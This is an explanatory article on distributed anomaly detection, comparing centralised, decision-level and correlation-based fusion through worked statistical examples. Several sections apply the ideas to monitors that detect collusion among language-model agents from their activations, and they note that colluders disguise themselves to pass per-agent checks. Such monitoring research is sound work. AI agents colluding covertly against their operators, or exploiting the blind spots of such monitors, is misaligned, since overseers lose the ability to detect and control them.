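# Centralised fusion, decision-level fusion and correlation-based detection in distributed anomaly detection

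## What distributed anomaly detection is and where the three approaches come from

Distributed anomaly detection is the search for abnormal behaviour in data from several sources. Engineers use it to monitor sensor networks and to detect attacks on computers. Since 2025, researchers have also applied it to groups of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that act and exchange messages with some independence. Each source is called a *node*. The *fusion centre* combines information from the nodes into one verdict, and it may be a server, a program or a person using a spreadsheet.

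Distributed anomaly detection is hard because an anomaly may exist only in the group. Suppose a committee of four, Ann, Ben, Carla and David, votes yes or no on twenty motions. Honest members vote independently, and each favours about half of the motions. Ann and Ben have secretly agreed to vote alike, and they do so on eighteen motions. Each still votes yes about ten times, so an auditor who reads either record alone will find nothing suspicious. Comparing the two records reveals the unusual agreement, since two independent voters would match on about ten motions, and on eighteen or more only about once in 5,000 tries.

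In this example, the members are the nodes and the auditor is the fusion centre. The pact is a case of *collusion*, covert coordination by some agents toward a goal their operator has not approved. The example simplifies by treating honest votes as independent. Real colleagues read the same papers and share some tastes, so they agree more often than independent voters would, and an auditor has to know how much agreement is normal before calling any of it suspicious.

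### Three kinds of anomaly

The standard vocabulary comes from *Anomaly Detection*, a survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009). The survey defines anomalies as patterns that depart from a well-defined notion of normal behaviour and sorts them into point, contextual and collective anomalies.

A point anomaly is a single observation that is unusual compared with the rest of the data, such as a card payment far above anything its owner usually spends. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its context. Chandola and colleagues describe a shopper whose weekly bill is $100 except in Christmas week, when it reaches $1,000. The same $1,000 bill in a week of July would be a contextual anomaly. A collective anomaly is a group of observations that is anomalous together, though each may look normal alone. Their examples include a heart trace in which an otherwise normal low value lasts too long,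 and a computer log that records a buffer overflow, a remote login and a file transfer in sequence. Each event can occur elsewhere in the log without being anomalous, but the sequence is typical of an attacker who breaks in through the web and copies data out.

Ann and Ben's pact is a collective anomaly whose parts belong to different nodes. Chandola and colleagues point out that collective anomalies can occur only where observations are related, for instance as neighbours in a sequence, on a map or in a graph. The committee members are related because they vote on the same motions. If the clerk keeps only the totals and loses the record of which vote went with which motion, the data no longer contain the anomaly.

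The type of an anomaly also depends on what the analyst counts as one observation. If the auditor treats a committee's whole voting sheet of eighty ballots as one observation and compares it with the sheets of thousands of other committees, the pact becomes a point anomaly, a single sheet that differs from the rest. Pooling the nodes' data lets the auditor change the unit of observation in this way.

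### Hypotheses, likelihood ratios and error rates

Statisticians treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses. The *null hypothesis* is that nothing is wrong, which here means that all four members vote independently. The *alternative hypothesis* here is that Ann and Ben coordinate. A hypothesis is *simple* if it fixes the probability of every possible data set, and *composite* otherwise. An auditor seldom knows in advance which members are colluding. Four people can form eleven groups of two or more (six pairs, four trios and the full committee), so "somebody is colluding" is a composite alternative with at least eleven versions, and more if the strength of the pact is also unknown.

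The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the data are if there is an anomaly, divided by how probable they are if there is none:

Λ(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x)

Here x stands for the data, p₁ for their probability under the alternative and p₀ for their probability under the null. Suppose the alternative is that Ann votes as if by the toss of a coin and Ben follows her nine times in ten. A motion on which they match is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable under the alternative as under the null, and a motion on which they differ is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as probable. Eighteen matches and two differences give

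Λ = 1.8¹⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 1,574.

This is strong evidence, but the ratio is not the probability of guilt. If only one pair in 10,000 has such a pact, a ratio of 1,574 still leaves the odds at about six to one against a pact.

For Ann alone, any particular run of twenty votes has probability (1/2)²⁰ under both hypotheses, so her likelihood ratio is 1. Ben's is also 1. The two hypotheses give each member the same *marginal distribution*, which is the distribution of one node's data ignoring the other nodes. No test that looks at each record separately can therefore do better than guessing.

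The committee example is deliberately extreme. Colluders may well look slightly odd individually, and it matters a great deal how much of the evidence lies in the separate records and how much in the relations between them. Chandola and colleagues list among the field's basic difficulties that malicious actors adapt to appear normal, and a colluder who knows that somebody inspects individual records will make their own record look normal first.

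A detector needs a threshold, and a stricter one raises fewer false alarms but misses more anomalies. Suppose the auditor raises an alarm whenever any pair in a committee matches on at least sixteen of the twenty motions. The *false-alarm rate*, the share of normal cases that trigger an alarm, is then about 3.5 per cent for honest committees. *Recall*, the share of true anomalies that the detector catches, is about 96 per cent for committees with a pact like Ann and Ben's. If the auditor requires eighteen matches instead, the false-alarm rate drops to about 0.12 per cent and recall to about 68 per cent. Which threshold is better depends on the number of cases. Among 10,000 honest committees, the looser threshold produces about 350 false alarms and the stricter one about 12. Chandola and colleagues make the same point about intrusion detection, where there are millions of records and a false-alarm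 rate of a few per cent can overwhelm an analyst.

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*), which plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the chance that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three colluding committees have top match counts of 19, 17 and 13, and three honest committees have 14, 12 and 11, the colluding committee has the higher count in eight of the nine possible pairs of one colluding and one honest committee. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Because the AUROC covers all thresholds together, a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many anomalies at the low false-alarm rate an operator needs.

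### Three ways of combining what the nodes know

*Centralised fusion* pools the nodes' raw data and tests them jointly. The auditor collects all eighty ballots and computes a likelihood ratio from them together.

*Decision-level fusion* reduces each node's data to a local score or a verdict, then combines the results. A *local score* is a single number for how suspicious a node looks on its own data, such as how far a committee member's tally of yes votes is from ten. The fusion centre might add the scores or count how many exceed a threshold. Chandola and colleagues similarly distinguish techniques that output a score from those that output a label, normal or anomalous, and note that a score lets the analyst choose the threshold afterwards. In the committee example, the choice of score matters more than how the scores are combined, because two members can each have a tally of ten whether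 they always vote the same way or always vote opposite ways.

*Correlation-based detection* looks for a change in the statistical relations between nodes. The auditor checks whether any two members give the same answer more often than members normally do, and ignores how often each says yes.

### Where the division comes from

Rose, Cullen and colleagues presented the three approaches as a known division of distributed anomaly detection in the first version (April 2026) of their paper *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. They credited the division to the 2009 survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar. The paper introduces NARCBench, a set of simulated group tasks in which some language-model agents collude and a monitor tries to detect the collusion from the agents' *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it reads or writes text.

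Chandola and colleagues' survey groups detection techniques by the field they come from (classification, nearest-neighbour methods, clustering, statistics, information theory and spectral methods), not into the three approaches covered here. It also divides anomalies into point, contextual and collective types, but that division has no bearing on how a fusion centre should combine what its nodes send. Chandola and colleagues discuss distributed detection only briefly. In a passage on sensor networks, they remark that the data come from separate places and so call for distributed data mining. In the concluding remarks, they mention distributed anomaly detection as a direction for future work and add that cooperating sites may also have to protect their data from one another.

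They leave out techniques for collective anomalies, the type that matters most here, because they think these techniques differ too much from the rest and need a separate discussion, for which they refer the reader to an extended version of the survey. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2007), the technical report behind the journal article, uses the same three types of anomaly and has a section on techniques for collective anomalies.

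Even so, the 2009 text contains the ingredients of all three approaches if the attributes of a single record are treated as nodes. One simple technique builds a separate histogram for each attribute, scores each attribute by how common its value is, and combines the scores. This is decision-level fusion on a small scale. Chandola and colleagues point out that it misses a record whose values are each common but whose combination is rare, as with Ann and Ben's votes.

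Another technique uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which normal data vary most and least. Records that follow the usual correlations stay near zero along the directions of least variation, while records that break them do not, so the technique works as a correlation-based detector. The survey also covers the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a record lies from the average after allowing for how the attributes normally vary together. Applying it to pooled readings from several nodes would be a form of centralised fusion. Chandola and colleagues did not propose the threefold division, although it could be built from the survey's material, so the citation supports at most the vocabulary of anomaly types.

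Rose and colleagues drop the division in their October 2026 revision and no longer cite the survey. They describe a single monitor with one sensor on each agent, and they use the term "sensor fusion" for the step that combines the sensors' signals into one statistic. A sensor may deliver raw activations, a soft local decision (a score) or a hard one (a verdict). The monitor then tests a composite hypothesis. The null is that no group of two or more agents is colluding, and the alternative is that at least one such group is, without specifying its members. They treat identifying the group as a separate problem, so a monitor can correctly detect collusion in a committee of four without identifying which agents are involved.

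This language is older and more exact because it comes from signal processing and hypothesis testing theory. The three labels are easier to remember, and they are useful as long as readers don't mistake them for an established taxonomy.

### What the nodes send and what the centre tests

Engineers who combine readings from radars, cameras and microphones have long used a different set of three categories: data-level, feature-level and decision-level fusion. If several microphones monitor a machine for faults, in data-level fusion each microphone transmits the sound itself. In feature-level fusion it transmits a summary, such as the loudness in a few frequency bands. In decision-level fusion it transmits only "healthy" or "faulty", perhaps with a degree of confidence.

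The two schemes partly overlap. Data-level fusion corresponds to centralised fusion, and decision-level fusion has the same name in both. The April scheme has no separate label for feature-level fusion. The engineers' scheme has no label for correlation-based detection because it sorts systems only by how much processing happens before anything leaves the node. A centre can look for relations at any stage of that processing, whether among raw sounds, loudness figures or verdicts.

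The April labels, in other words, answer two questions. "Centralised" and "decision-level" describe what the nodes send, whereas "correlation-based" describes what the centre tests. A system needs an answer to both, and nothing prevents it from being centralised and correlation-based at once. Rose and colleagues supply a case in a statistic they call Activation Alignment. The monitor receives the full activation vector of every agent, which makes the method centralised. It then computes the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors, a measure that is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and averages over the pairs. The quantity under test is a relation between agents. (It is a similarity within one episode and not a correlation over many, but the monitor uses it in the same way, by asking whether the relation differs from its normal level.)

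Their Peak Suspicion statistic is in the opposite corner of the table, which shows the four combinations. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, turns each agent's activations into one score, and the monitor uses only the highest score.

| | The centre tests how odd each node is | The centre tests how the nodes relate |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes send raw data | The auditor receives every ballot and counts each member's yes votes | The auditor receives every ballot and counts the matches for each pair; Activation Alignment |
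| Nodes send local scores | The auditor receives one suspicion score per member and looks at the highest; Peak Suspicion | The auditor receives one score per member after each meeting and checks whether two members' scores rise and fall together |

Some methods fit more than one of the three approaches. In a method Rose and colleagues call Sorted Concatenation, the monitor ranks the agents by their probe scores, joins their full activation vectors end to end in that order, and trains a classifier on the result. In April they called it a hybrid. It is centralised in that the agents must send the monitor their full vectors, but the classifier can detect anomalies in single agents, patterns across agents, or both.

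A full likelihood ratio on pooled data also covers both columns. It uses evidence of every departure from the null that the alternative describes, both in the separate records and in the relations between them, so a test for correlation on the same data uses only part of that evidence. Asking whether correlation-based detection beats centralised fusion therefore mixes two questions, which test to run and what data to run it on. An informative comparison holds one of the two fixed. The auditor can run two different tests on the same eighty ballots, or run one test twice, first on the ballots and then on whatever summary the members' offices were willing to send.

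## Centralised fusion and the joint test on pooled data

*Multi-Target Detection for Cognitive MIMO Radar Networks* (2025) describes centralised fusion for a group of radars. Each radar sends a central node its entire received signal rather than a score computed from it, which takes far more communication but improves detection. The centralised test is also a benchmark, because its performance is the best achievable from the data if communication is unlimited.

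### The joint likelihood-ratio test

Barbarossa, Sardellitti and Di Lorenzo (2013), in *Distributed detection and estimation in wireless sensor networks*, set out the procedure. Each of N nodes sends its measurements, and the centre places them side by side to form one joint observation x = (x₁, …, x_N). It then computes the joint likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = p₁(x₁, …, x_N) / p₀(x₁, …, x_N)

and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold γ. Both p₁ and p₀ are joint distributions. They give a probability to every combination of readings, so they describe how the nodes vary together as well as how each one behaves.

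If the centre knows both distributions, no test on the same data has higher recall than the likelihood-ratio test at the same false-alarm rate. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A test amounts to a list of the data sets that trigger an alarm. Adding a data set x to the list raises recall by p₁(x), its probability under the anomaly, and raises the false-alarm rate by p₀(x), its probability under the null. The likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) is therefore the recall gained per unit of false-alarm rate. To maximise recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, the test adds data sets in descending order of this ratio until it reaches that rate. Any other list with the same false-alarm rate swaps some data sets above the threshold for others at or below it. The two groups are equally probable under the null, so the swap cannot raise recall and will usually lower it.

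Under the Neyman–Pearson criterion, the threshold depends on the false-alarm rate the operator will tolerate. Under a Bayes criterion, it depends on how common anomalies are and how bad each kind of error is. Barbarossa and colleagues point out that the test is otherwise the same. If one pair in 10,000 has a pact and both kinds of error are equally bad, the Bayes threshold is 9,999, so Ann and Ben's ratio of 1,574 would not trigger an alarm.

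The centre can also postpone its decision. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) analyses a two-sensor test with two thresholds. The centre declares an anomaly if the joint ratio is above the upper threshold, declares no anomaly if it is below the lower one, and otherwise waits for more readings.

The lemma applies only to the likelihood ratio, not to everything a centre might do with pooled data. *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?* (2026) examines radio receivers that pool their readings by averaging them. If an anomaly reaches only one of N receivers, averaging divides its strength relative to the noise by √N. With 16 receivers, a shift of four standard deviations at one of them becomes a shift of one standard deviation in the average. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, recall falls from about 95 per cent for that receiver alone to about 9 per cent for the average.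 Averaging helps when the anomaly reaches every receiver equally, because it then multiplies the anomaly's strength relative to the noise by √N.

### When a local score is enough

Suppose the nodes are independent given the hypothesis. In other words, once it is settled whether there is an anomaly, one node's reading carries no further information about another's. The joint probability is then the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of the joint ratio is a sum:

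log Λ(x) = log Λ₁(x₁) + … + log Λ_N(x_N)

Each node can compute its own term from its own data. A microphone that has recorded an hour of sound can send a single number, and the centre will reach exactly the verdict it would have reached with the recordings. Barbarossa and colleagues add that relay nodes can combine the terms on the way, which saves more traffic. In this case decision-level fusion loses nothing, provided that the local score is the log-likelihood ratio and that the node sends it in full. (Rounding it to a one-bit verdict does lose information.)

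Raw data can therefore matter only when the nodes' readings depend on one another. Tsitsiklis's *Decentralized Detection* explains that the readings are independent if the sensors are looking for a known signal and each has its own separate noise. They are dependent if the sensors share noise or the signal is unknown. As an example of an unknown signal, suppose several microphones, each with separate noise, listen for a machine fault that may be loud or faint. Under the alternative hypothesis, that there is a fault, a loud reading at one microphone makes a loud reading at another more probable because both pick up the same sound.

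In Ann and Ben's case, the anomaly is the dependence between them. Their local log-likelihood ratios sum to zero, but their joint log-likelihood ratio is about 7.4.

In an intermediate case, such as a network that measures temperature across a landscape, a reading may depend directly only on the readings next to it. Barbarossa and colleagues show that the joint distribution then splits into factors, each involving a small group of nodes. Each group can pool its raw data locally and pass on only the value of its factor under each hypothesis. The centre still obtains the exact joint ratio, but the engineer has to know which nodes depend on which before forming the groups. An auditor who doesn't know who has made a pact can't deliberately put Ann and Ben in the same group.

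### An example with shared noise

Imagine two neighbouring greenhouses, each with a thermometer. The weather raises and lowers both temperatures together, with a standard deviation of 5°C. Each thermometer also has its own error, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. A heater fault would warm the first greenhouse by 2°C and leave the second unaffected. Measured as departures from the usual temperature, the readings are

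x₁ = a + w + e₁

x₂ = w + e₂

where w is the effect of the weather, e₁ and e₂ are the thermometers' errors, and a is 2 if there is a fault and 0 otherwise. All the noise is Gaussian, which means that it follows the bell curve.

In the first reading alone, the fault is a shift of 2°C against a standard deviation of about 5°C. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a test on this reading has a recall of about 2.7 per cent. The second reading has the same distribution with or without the fault, so a test on it can only guess. Subtracting the second reading from the first removes the weather:

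x₁ − x₂ = a + e₁ − e₂

The remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7°C, so the fault is now a shift of 2.8 standard deviations. Recall rises to about 69 per cent at the same false-alarm rate.

The joint likelihood ratio leads to almost the same calculation. Bajović, Jakovetić and colleagues (2010), in *Distributed Detection over Random Networks*, give the general formula for a shift in the mean of correlated Gaussian readings. The test multiplies each reading by a weight from the vector

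v = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average readings with and without the anomaly. S is the *covariance matrix*, a table of how much each reading varies and how each pair varies together. In the greenhouses, each reading has a variance of 25.25 and the covariance between them is 25, which gives

log Λ = 4.02(x₁ − 1) − 3.98x₂.

The second thermometer has nearly as much weight as the first because it measures the weather, even though the fault never changes its reading. If each greenhouse sent only its local log-likelihood ratio, the second greenhouse would send zero every day, and recall at the centre would fall back to 2.7 per cent.

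Even so, the greenhouses don't need to send every reading. The log-ratio has one term per thermometer, so if the noise is independent from day to day, each greenhouse can add up a month of readings and send the total. Bajović and colleagues use this property to do without a fusion centre. Their sensors repeatedly average such terms with their neighbours, and if information spreads fast enough, the probability of error shrinks at the same exponential rate as in the best centralised test. However, each sensor must know its own weight, and the weights come from the joint distribution, so they can't be worked out from one greenhouse's readings alone.

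This shortcut works because the fault changes the average readings but not their covariance. If an anomaly changes how the readings vary together, the log-ratio contains products such as x₁x₂. The centre then has to pair each reading with the other node's reading from the same moment, which it can't do from monthly totals. The same is true of Ann and Ben's votes, which the auditor has to compare motion by motion.

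In *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors*, Sanjari, Saldi and colleagues (2025) consider sensors that can send only a limited set of messages. They report that the literature contains no general, computationally feasible way to find the best local rules for summarising observations when those observations are dependent. An engineer who suspects dependence but cannot describe it therefore has good reason to collect the raw data.

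### The cost of learning the joint distribution

So far we have assumed that the centre has both distributions. In practice it has to estimate them, and a joint distribution has many more unknowns than the nodes' separate distributions. A covariance matrix for p variables has p(p+1)/2 distinct entries. Four nodes with ten measurements each give p = 40 and 820 entries, of which 600 are covariances between measurements at different nodes. Four AI agents that each supplied 4,096 activations would give about 134 million entries.

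The centre often has no examples of the anomaly, so it can estimate only the normal distribution and measure how far a new record lies from it, for instance with the Mahalanobis distance. Too little data distorts this distance badly. With 40 Gaussian variables and a known mean and covariance matrix, 1 per cent of normal records have a squared distance above 64. If the centre estimates the mean and covariance matrix from only 80 normal records, about three-quarters of new normal records exceed 64.

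Lazarevic, Srivastava and colleagues correct for this in *Theoretically optimal distributed anomaly detection* with a standard threshold formula that accounts for the number of records. In this example, the formula raises the threshold from 64 to about 169. The false-alarm rate returns to 1 per cent, but an anomaly must be much larger to trigger an alarm. With 40 records or fewer, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the centre cannot compute the distance.

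Another option is to join the nodes' data into one long vector and train a classifier on labelled cases, without estimating the distributions. Researchers have done this with the pooled activations of AI agents. When labelled cases are scarce, the classifier overfits, learning accidental features of the training cases that don't recur in new ones. A linear classifier with p inputs can perfectly separate any p + 1 cases, barring coincidences such as three points on a line, even if the labels are random. With 16,384 activations and 200 labelled episodes, a perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence that the classifier has learned anything about collusion.

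The usual remedy is to reduce the number of variables first, often by principal component analysis, keeping the directions in which the data vary most. But anomalies need not appear in those directions. In the greenhouses, the first component is essentially the average of the two readings and accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variance. The second is their difference, where the fault mainly appears. If the centre keeps only the first component, which mostly reflects the weather, the shift caused by the fault falls from 2.8 standard deviations to 0.2.

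Lazarevic and colleagues observed the same effect with two statistics. T² measures how far a record departs from normal along the retained directions, and Q sums its squared departures along the leftover directions. In one synthetic data set, they placed the anomalies close to the retained directions, and T² detected them perfectly while Q did less well. In another, they placed the anomalies where they would show up in the leftover directions, and Q did better. On real data, Q was better for mammography records and computer intrusions, and T² was better for satellite images and rooftops. They recommend monitoring both, since an operator seldom knows in advance where an anomaly will appear. Engineers have also used the leftover directions to find anomalies in network traffic.

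### Summaries that reproduce the pooled result

Sending raw data uses a lot of a battery-powered sensor's energy. According to the survey *Advancements of Data Anomaly Detection Research in Wireless Sensor Networks*, transmitting one bit takes as much energy as thousands of processor operations. Designers therefore look for summaries from which the centre can compute the same result as it would from the raw data.

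Rajasegarar, Bezdek and colleagues (2009), in *Elliptical anomalies in wireless sensor networks*, found such a summary for one class of anomalies. They describe normal data by an ellipse (an ellipsoid in higher dimensions) and treat points outside it as anomalous. On sensor readings from the Intel Berkeley Research Laboratory, their distributed algorithm detected these anomalies exactly as accurately as a centralised scheme and significantly reduced the network's energy consumption.

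The saving arises because a mean and a covariance matrix are enough to specify an ellipse. If a node has recorded temperature and humidity 1,000 times, the raw data consist of 2,000 numbers, while the summary needs six: two means, three covariance entries and the number of readings.

Lazarevic and colleagues show why merging such summaries can be exact. If site l has n_l records with mean μ_l and covariance Σ_l, then the covariance Σ of all n records together satisfies

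(n − 1)Σ = Σ_l-terms − nμμᵀ, where each site's term is (n_l − 1)Σ_l + n_l μ_l μ_lᵀ

and μ is the overall mean. With one variable, the formula is easy to check. Site A has readings of 1 and 3 (mean 2, variance 2), and site B has 5 and 7 (mean 6, variance 2). The sites' terms are 10 and 74, and subtracting 4 × 4² = 64 leaves 20. Dividing by 3 gives a variance of 6.67, exactly as for the four readings together.

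In the synthetic experiments, ten sites each held about 20,000 records of 30 variables. Each site's raw data would come to about 600,000 numbers, but its mean, covariance matrix and record count take only 496 numbers. The distributed and centralised versions performed identically on both the synthetic and real data sets. Their agreement doesn't require the data to be Gaussian, because T² and Q use only the overall mean and covariance. If an ellipse describes the data poorly, it affects both versions equally.

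Other boundaries are harder to merge. *Quarter sphere based distributed anomaly detection in wireless sensor networks* (Rajasegarar, Leckie and colleagues, 2007) used support vector machines, which draw a boundary around most of the normal data. Its position depends on individual extreme readings, so means and covariances are not enough to reproduce it. On data from sensors on Great Duck Island, the distributed version was only comparable in accuracy to the centralised one. A single ellipse fits badly when normal data form several clusters, so *Ellipsoidal neighbourhood outlier factor for distributed anomaly detection in resource constrained networks* (Rajasegarar, Gluhak and colleagues) later allowed several ellipsoids per node.

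The exact results also assume that the sites all measure the same variables and that the centre stacks their records into one long table. If both greenhouses record temperature and humidity, the stacked table has two columns, and its covariance matrix shows how temperature varies with humidity. The centre can use this matrix to detect a reading that is unusually humid for its temperature, but the matrix doesn't show how the temperature in one greenhouse varies with the temperature in the other. For that, the centre must put simultaneous readings side by side in a table with four columns. The covariances between greenhouses cannot be calculated from each greenhouse's separate means and covariances.

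## Decision-level fusion and the weighting of local verdicts

Decision-level fusion has two stages. Each node reduces its data to a short message, often a single bit meaning "alarm" or "silence", and the centre then combines the messages into a verdict. Chamberland and Veeravalli (2007) write in *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* that engineers worked out most of the theory in the 1980s and early 1990s for networks of radars, because sending data was expensive at the time. They point out that choosing what each node should send is harder than combining the messages. Once that choice is made, the centre can treat the messages as its data and apply an ordinary likelihood-ratio test.

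### Local thresholds

Tenney and Sandell began this theory in 1981 with two nodes and two hypotheses, and later authors extended their result to any number of nodes. If the nodes' readings are independent given the hypothesis, each node need only compute its own likelihood ratio and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. No other way of producing one-bit messages leads to a better verdict at the centre. Tsitsiklis shows that the same holds for longer messages. A node that can send one of four messages divides the range of its likelihood ratio into four intervals and reports which interval the ratio falls in.

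Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, sketch a proof based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The proof starts with any set of local rules and replaces each with a likelihood-ratio test that has the same local false-alarm rate. Because the nodes are independent, these rates alone determine how often each pattern of alarms occurs in normal conditions, so nothing changes at the centre. When there is an anomaly, by the lemma, each node raises an alarm at least as often as before. Under the best rule for combining the messages, an additional local alarm never turns a central alarm into a non-alarm, so the extra local alarms cannot reduce the centre's recall.

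The proof establishes the form of each node's test but not its threshold. The best threshold for one node depends on the thresholds of the others, even if all the nodes are identical. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) gives a small example that can be pictured as two smoke detectors in a house. If there is no fire, each detector senses no smoke with probability 4/5 and faint smoke with probability 1/5. If there is a fire, it senses no smoke, faint smoke or thick smoke, each with probability 1/3. Fire and no fire are equally likely, and each detector can send only one bit.

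The likelihood ratio is about 0.42 for no smoke, 1.67 for faint smoke and infinite for thick smoke. A detector working alone should therefore raise an alarm at faint smoke, since a ratio above 1 makes a fire the likelier explanation. Suppose both detectors do this and the centre declares a fire if either one alarms. It then raises a false alarm in 36 per cent of cases without a fire and misses 11 per cent of fires, for an average error of 23.6 per cent. If both detectors wait for thick smoke, there are no false alarms, but the centre misses 44 per cent of fires and the average error is 22.2 per cent. The best arrangement is for one detector to alarm at faint smoke and the other only at thick smoke, which brings the error down to 21.1 per cent. (With both detectors' full readings, the centre could reach 18.7 per cent.)

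The reason is that a detector's message affects the verdict only when the other detector is silent. Its threshold should therefore be

P(other detector silent, given no fire) / P(other detector silent, given a fire).

If the other detector alarms only at thick smoke, the threshold is 1/(2/3) = 1.5, so faint smoke should trigger an alarm because its ratio is 1.67. If the other detector already alarms at faint smoke, the threshold is 0.8/(1/3) = 2.4, so faint smoke should not trigger an alarm. The stricter detector misses two fires in three, which would be a poor record for a detector working alone. Tsitsiklis warns against reading the messages as tentative local verdicts because the messages that help the centre most can be very poor verdicts in themselves.

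With many nodes, finding the best set of thresholds takes a lot of computation. Calculating the error for one set of 20 different thresholds requires adding up the probabilities of 2²⁰ (more than a million) patterns of alarms. Engineers also have to choose a rule for combining the messages. Viswanathan and Varshney count only the rules in which an extra alarm never cancels a verdict of "anomaly", and find 168 for four nodes and 7,581 for five. Engineers therefore often improve one node's threshold at a time while holding the others fixed. Chamberland and Veeravalli note that the error never rises from one step to the next, but that the procedure can stop before it reaches the best solution.

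Designers often give identical nodes the same threshold to simplify the calculation. With 20 nodes, the sum then has only 21 terms, one for each possible number of alarms. Tsitsiklis proved that for one-bit messages and two hypotheses, a common threshold lets the probability of error shrink at the best possible exponential rate as nodes are added. In numerical experiments with small networks, a common threshold was often optimal or close to it. It still has to be chosen carefully. In another of his examples, each node alarms whenever its reading is more probable under the anomaly than under the null. If the operator holds one kind of error at a fixed rate, the other kind can then shrink more slowly than necessary by an arbitrarily large factor.

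### The Chair–Varshney rule

*Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* points out that Tenney and Sandell did not consider how a centre should combine the messages. Chair and Varshney solved that problem in 1986 for nodes whose local tests are already fixed. Their rule requires each node's recall (Pd) and false-alarm rate (Pf).

Ciuonzo and Salvo Rossi (2016), in *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches*, derive the rule from the likelihood ratio of the messages. As with raw readings, independence given the hypothesis makes its logarithm a sum with one term per node. A node alarms with probability Pd under the anomaly and Pf under the null, and stays silent with probability 1 − Pd or 1 − Pf, so the sum is

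log Λ = (sum over alarming nodes of log(Pd/Pf)) + (sum over silent nodes of log((1 − Pd)/(1 − Pf)))

The centre declares an anomaly if the sum exceeds a threshold. If anomalies are as common as normal cases and false alarms are as bad as missed anomalies, the threshold is zero.

Suppose a warehouse has a camera, a door sensor and a microphone to detect intruders. Their values of (Pd, Pf) are (0.9, 0.05), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2). Their contributions to the sum, in natural logarithms, are as follows.

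| Node | If it alarms | If it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | log(0.9/0.05) = +2.89 | log(0.1/0.95) = −2.25 |
| Door sensor | log(0.7/0.1) = +1.95 | log(0.3/0.9) = −1.10 |
| Microphone | log(0.6/0.2) = +1.10 | log(0.4/0.8) = −0.69 |

If only the camera raises an alarm, the sum is 2.89 − 1.10 − 0.69 = 1.10. This pattern is three times as probable with an intruder as without one, so at equal priors the centre declares an intruder, although a majority vote would not. If the door sensor and the microphone raise alarms but the camera doesn't, the sum is about 0.8, and the centre again declares an intruder. A lone alarm from the door sensor or the microphone gives a negative sum. At equal priors, the centre therefore raises an alarm if the camera does or if both of the other nodes do.

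A silent node can contribute substantially to the fused decision. The camera's silence counts for more than the door sensor's alarm, because a camera that catches 90 per cent of intruders would probably have detected an intruder if one were present.

A node has no influence if its Pd equals its Pf, because both of its logarithms are zero. This is true of verdicts on Ann's and Ben's tallies of yes votes, so the sum stays at zero no matter how many the auditor collects.

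In practice, Pd is hard to estimate because doing so requires examples of the anomaly, whereas an operator can estimate Pf by observing the nodes in normal conditions. Ciuonzo and Salvo Rossi study sensors that detect a target of unknown position and power. A sensor near the target has a high Pd and a distant one has a low Pd, but the centre cannot determine which sensors are near. They therefore treat the Chair–Varshney rule as an upper limit on performance rather than a usable method.

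*Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* proposes estimating both numbers during operation. To assess a node, the centre combines the verdicts of all the other nodes, treats the result as the truth, and counts how often the node agrees with it. To limit mistakes, the method separates these combined verdicts into reliable and unreliable ones.

### Voting rules

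Simpler rules need no weights. Under the OR rule, the centre raises an alarm if any node does, and under the AND rule only if all of them do. Under a k-of-n rule, it raises an alarm if at least k of the n nodes do, so OR is 1-of-n, AND is n-of-n and a majority vote lies between them. Ciuonzo and Salvo Rossi call this comparison of the number of alarms with a threshold the "counting rule".

The table below compares the rules for the warehouse. Its last column is the average of the false-alarm rate and the share of intruders missed, which is the probability of error at equal priors.

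| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair–Varshney | 94.2% | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| Camera alone | 90.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| OR | 98.8% | 31.6% | 16.4% |
| AND | 37.8% | 0.1% | 31.2% |

The majority vote does worse than the camera alone because the two weaker nodes can outvote the camera. Adding nodes improves the final verdict only if the centre combines the local verdicts well.

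The OR and AND rules do badly here because the table assumes equal priors and equally bad errors. If only one night in 100 has an intruder, the sum has to exceed log 99, or about 4.6. It does so only when all three nodes raise an alarm (5.9), so the Chair–Varshney rule becomes the AND rule. If the priors are equal but missing an intruder is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to about −3.0. Any single alarm is then enough, so the Chair–Varshney rule becomes the OR rule. No threshold turns it into a majority vote, because an alarm from the camera alone is stronger evidence than alarms from both the door sensor and the microphone.

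Voting is optimal if all the nodes have the same Pd and Pf. Each alarm then adds the same amount and each silence subtracts the same amount, so only the number of alarms matters. For ten nodes with Pd = 0.8 and Pf = 0.1, the Chair–Varshney rule requires five alarms at equal priors, six if one case in 100 is an anomaly and seven if one in 10,000 is. Chamberland and Veeravalli describe a more symmetrical case in which a majority vote is best. The two hypotheses are equally likely, the signal is either +m or −m, and each node reports only the sign of its noisy reading.

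*Measurement-based statistical fusion methods for distributed sensor networks* traces the simple majority rule to Condorcet's eighteenth-century model of a jury whose members judge independently. It also credits Chow with showing that a weighted majority is the best way to combine independent pattern recognisers.

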